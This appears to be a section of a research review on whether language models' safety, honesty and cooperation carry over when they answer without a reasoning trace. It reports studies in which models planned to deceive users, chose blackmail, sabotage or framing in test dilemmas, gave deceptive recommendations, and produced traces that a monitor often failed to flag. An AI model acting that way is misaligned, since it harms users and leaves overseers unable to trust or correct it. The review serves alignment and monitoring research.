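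Training on answers alone also changed the models' reasoning. Some traces contained explicit plans to deceive the user, and others gave harmless-sounding justifications for dangerous advice. This training included no bad reasoning, so the models might instead have used their traces to reject bad answers.

A habit can transfer between formats and still be stronger in one than the other. For example, a model that misbehaved in 40% of its direct answers and 10% of its reasoned ones would still show transfer. Good habits may not transfer as easily as bad ones.

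### Rules learned through a trace

In December 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. If a user asks how to get into a locked phone, the model might recall a privacy rule in its trace, consider whether the phone belongs to the user, and decide to explain the official reset procedure but not how to get round the lock. A model writes the training examples with the rules in its prompt. The developers then remove the rules from the prompt, so the trained model has to remember them.

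*STAR-1* (2025) describes one way to make such examples. The researchers wrote a policy for each of eight harm categories, based on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They paired 41,000 harmful instructions with the matching policies and had a model write a trace and an answer for each pair. They then selected 1,000 examples for training.

If a model's caution depends on recalling a rule in its written reasoning and applying it, the model may lose some of that caution when it has to answer directly. But training on reasoning traces might also make the model better at refusing directly, much as Liu and colleagues' household agents became better at acting directly. No published experiment seems to have trained a model with deliberative alignment and then measured how much of the added caution remains without the trace.

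*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from tests of four open reasoning models with and without thinking. Thinking made three of them more likely to comply with requests, but made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with deliberative alignment, so we would expect this result if some of the model's caution depended on its reasoning trace. But this evidence is weak because the four models differ in many other ways. GPT-OSS also has no setting that turns thinking off completely, so the test put it in an unfamiliar format.

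Yu and colleagues' distilled model kept a narrower habit, ignoring a user's misleading hint, when it answered without reasoning first. However, they had trained that model on direct answers, not on written reasoning.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested whether a model behaves better in new situations if it learns why an action is right. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different examples.

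| Added training examples | Approximate size | Misaligned choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and more ethical explanation | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The examples in the second and third rows all showed the model behaving well in similar dilemmas. For the third row, the researchers told the model to be open about its reasoning and respect human decisions while it wrote the examples, then removed these instructions before training. The resulting replies explained the ethical considerations more fully, and training on them worked much better.

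In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma. In one, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act with less human approval. The quality of the replies mattered here too. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the trained model still made misaligned choices 19% of the time.

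Training on cases like the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The advice-trained model did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour. A developer who checked only the original test could therefore have mistaken a narrow fix for a general one.

This is evidence of transfer from one situation to another, but not from written-out reasoning to direct answers. Claude's extended thinking was off in all these training sets, but its visible replies contained the explanations. In the printed test examples, the model also writes out its options before it acts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the model would behave if it had to choose an action immediately.

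Values and habits don't carry over reliably even between situations. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results fit this view, since they tried several training sets that worked badly before finding ones that worked well. Removing the reasoning trace is another change of context, so a developer would need to test its effects separately.

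### Refusing harmful requests

Many comparisons of the same model in both modes use Qwen3, because its thinking switch doesn't change the weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four small versions of Qwen3 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) used two other sets of harmful requests (HEx-PHI and HarmBench) and AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents.

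The table gives the share of replies that the judges considered harmful or misaligned.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | 18.3% | 20.0% | not tested | not tested |
| WildJailbreak | 35.4% | 41.4% | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| HEx-PHI | 9.8% | 15.7% | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| HarmBench | 14.5% | 19.0% | 4.5% | 30.2% |
| AgentHarm | 23.1% | 26.9% | 13.5% | 28.9% |

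Thinking increased the share of harmful responses in every comparison. In Latif and colleagues' test, the increase was statistically significant for the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but the 8-billion model's increase was only 1.7 points. The effect on Qwen3-32B was much larger. It was safer than Qwen3-8B on all four shared tests with thinking off, but not with thinking on.

Switching off these models' reasoning would therefore have preserved their caution and even increased it. "Off" here means only that the model writes no separate reasoning trace. It may still reason in its reply, as Wang and colleagues found Qwen3 often does in no-think mode.

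The pattern isn't universal, even within the Qwen3 family. In *SafeRBench* (2025), thinking made the smallest and largest models riskier but mid-sized ones safer, with more refusals. That benchmark also measures how easily someone could act on a harmful reply, so it doesn't directly replicate the other tests. Its results are still a reason not to assume that thinking has the same effect at every size.

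Ri and colleagues tested models on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, because harmful requests alone can't show whether thinking worsens a model's judgement or just makes it more willing to help. They ran each request 32 times with thinking on and 32 times with it off, and recorded whether the model refused in most runs of each mode. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome in both modes, depending on the model and the type of request.

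Thinking did not make any model consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B comply less with both. Part of the increase in the Qwen3 table may therefore come from a greater general willingness to comply rather than a weaker ability to recognise harm.

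The outcome was also predictable early. A linear probe on the first token of the trace predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. Ri and colleagues then stopped traces partway and had the model write eight final replies from each stopping point. They measured disagreement between the replies as

4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of replies that refused. The value is 1 if the replies split evenly and 0 if they all agree. After a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 for every model, roughly what we would get if 19 out of 20 replies agreed. This test can't rule out that the first fifth of the trace settled the matter, but it does suggest that the rest rarely changed the outcome.

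The rest of the trace still often read as if the model were undecided. In about 74% of the apparent changes of mind, where the trace switched between arguments for refusing and arguments for complying, at least 95% of the possible replies already had the same outcome.

Traces appear far more dangerous in another result. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examined two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on reasoning examples. The models wrote a trace for some harmful requests and answered others directly. With a trace, 42% and 39% of their replies were harmful, and without one, 2% and 4% were.

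But the models determined which requests got a trace. They may have refused the most obviously dangerous ones immediately and reasoned about the rest, in which case the groups weren't comparable. A model can also reason more and still become safer. The researchers trained a version of the 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty intended to protect a safety-related direction in its hidden states. That version wrote a trace every time, yet only 10% of its replies were harmful, compared with 20% overall for the original model.

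### Honesty with and without reasoning

The evidence on honesty favours keeping the reasoning trace. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option when honesty had negative consequences. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the manager would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

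To test direct answers, the researchers measured the model's probabilities for options A and B immediately after the question. This is true answer-only inference, unlike most of the refusal tests. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning first made the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the amount of reasoning made little difference.

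So a model may be somewhat less honest when it answers without reasoning first, yet still make the honest choice in most cases. But the test measures only what a model recommends, and a model that gives honest advice might still deceive someone when acting as an agent.

Yuan and colleagues doubt that persuasive arguments explain the whole effect. In their tests, rewording the question, sampling another response or adding random noise to the hidden states changed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. They suggest that honesty is the model's more stable state, so generating more text tends to return the model to it, whatever the text contains. If they are right, asking a question in several ways and taking the majority answer might recover some of the lost honesty without written reasoning.

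### Cooperation in economic games

Reasoning seems to have the opposite effect on cooperation. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used several economic games. In one, four players each start with 100 points and decide whether to put them into a shared pot, which is doubled and divided equally. If everyone contributes, each player finishes with 200 points. But each player gets back only 50 points from their own contribution of 100, so keeping the points pays better whatever the others do.

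GPT-4o contributed in 96 out of 100 games when it answered in one step, but in only 33 when the researchers led it through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision reduced cooperation by 58%.

Part of this drop may come from the steps themselves. GPT-4o generated them from the original prompt, and one printed sequence ended with an instruction to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". That instruction encourages keeping the money more than a neutral request to think would.

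Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a cleaner comparison because it has a built-in thinking mode. With thinking on, it contributed to the pot in 93 games, compared with 99 with thinking off. It cooperated in 96 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma instead of 100, and when it was free to split a sum with another player, it gave away 32% instead of 41%. These changes are much smaller than GPT-4o's.

The largest gaps are between different models. OpenAI's o1 contributed in 20 games, against 96 for GPT-4o, and the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in 2, against 100 for the ordinary version. The models in each pair were trained differently, so their reasoning traces may not be the cause. When games lasted ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players earned 740.

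Li and Shirado compare their results to a study in which people who decided quickly cooperated more, though they note that researchers still dispute its interpretation. The similarity doesn't extend to honesty. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people became less honest when they had more time to think, whereas reasoning made the models more honest.

Keeping the money is the best move for a player who cares only about their own score in a single game, so it isn't necessarily a sign of bad values. Switching off reasoning may make a model more generous only because it calculates less. The same model might be too trusting in a negotiation where its user expects it to protect their interests.

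### What an overseer loses

When a model answers without a reasoning trace, an overseer can still see a harmful reply but loses any warning the model would have written beforehand. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, 67% of the traces before harmful replies explicitly mentioned a safety or ethical concern, and more than 90% presented the reply as helping the user. A monitor could look for traces that raise a concern and then dismiss it, but its usefulness would also depend on how often traces before harmless replies do the same.

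The loss matters most when the action looks innocent. An overseer can recognise instructions for a weapon without knowing why the model wrote them, but a deleted file might be routine tidying or an attempt to hide a mistake. (A trace can also cause harm of its own. Latif and colleagues score it separately because it may contain dangerous instructions even when the final answer is a refusal.)

A common reply is that losing an unfaithful trace may matter little, because such a trace gives false assurance. Yuan and colleagues provide some support for this. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict decisions from Gemma 3 27B's reasoning traces, half of which led to deceptive recommendations. If a trace revealed the decision, they cut it off just before that point. Gemini correctly identified about 97% of the traces that led to honest recommendations but only 53% of those that led to deceptive ones,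 a rate they describe as no better than chance.

Gemini did better as a monitor than this suggests. It would have flagged 53% of the deceptive cases and only 3% of the honest ones, so about 95% of its flags would have been correct. The false assurance comes from the traces it didn't flag, about a third of which led to deception. That share would be lower in ordinary use, where fewer recommendations are deceptive. A real overseer could also read the ending that the researchers removed.

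Rerunning a request with thinking on wouldn't reliably show why the model answered as it did with thinking off. Qwen3-32B gave harmful replies to 4.5% of HarmBench requests without thinking and 30.2% with it, so the reasoning in the second run would often lead to a different decision from the one being explained.

Hidden states are a possible substitute for written reasoning, since Ri and colleagues' probe could usually predict a refusal before the model had written any. But the researchers had thousands of replies that software could label as refusals or compliance, and deception is much harder to label. A probe that predicts what a model will do also doesn't show why the model will do it.
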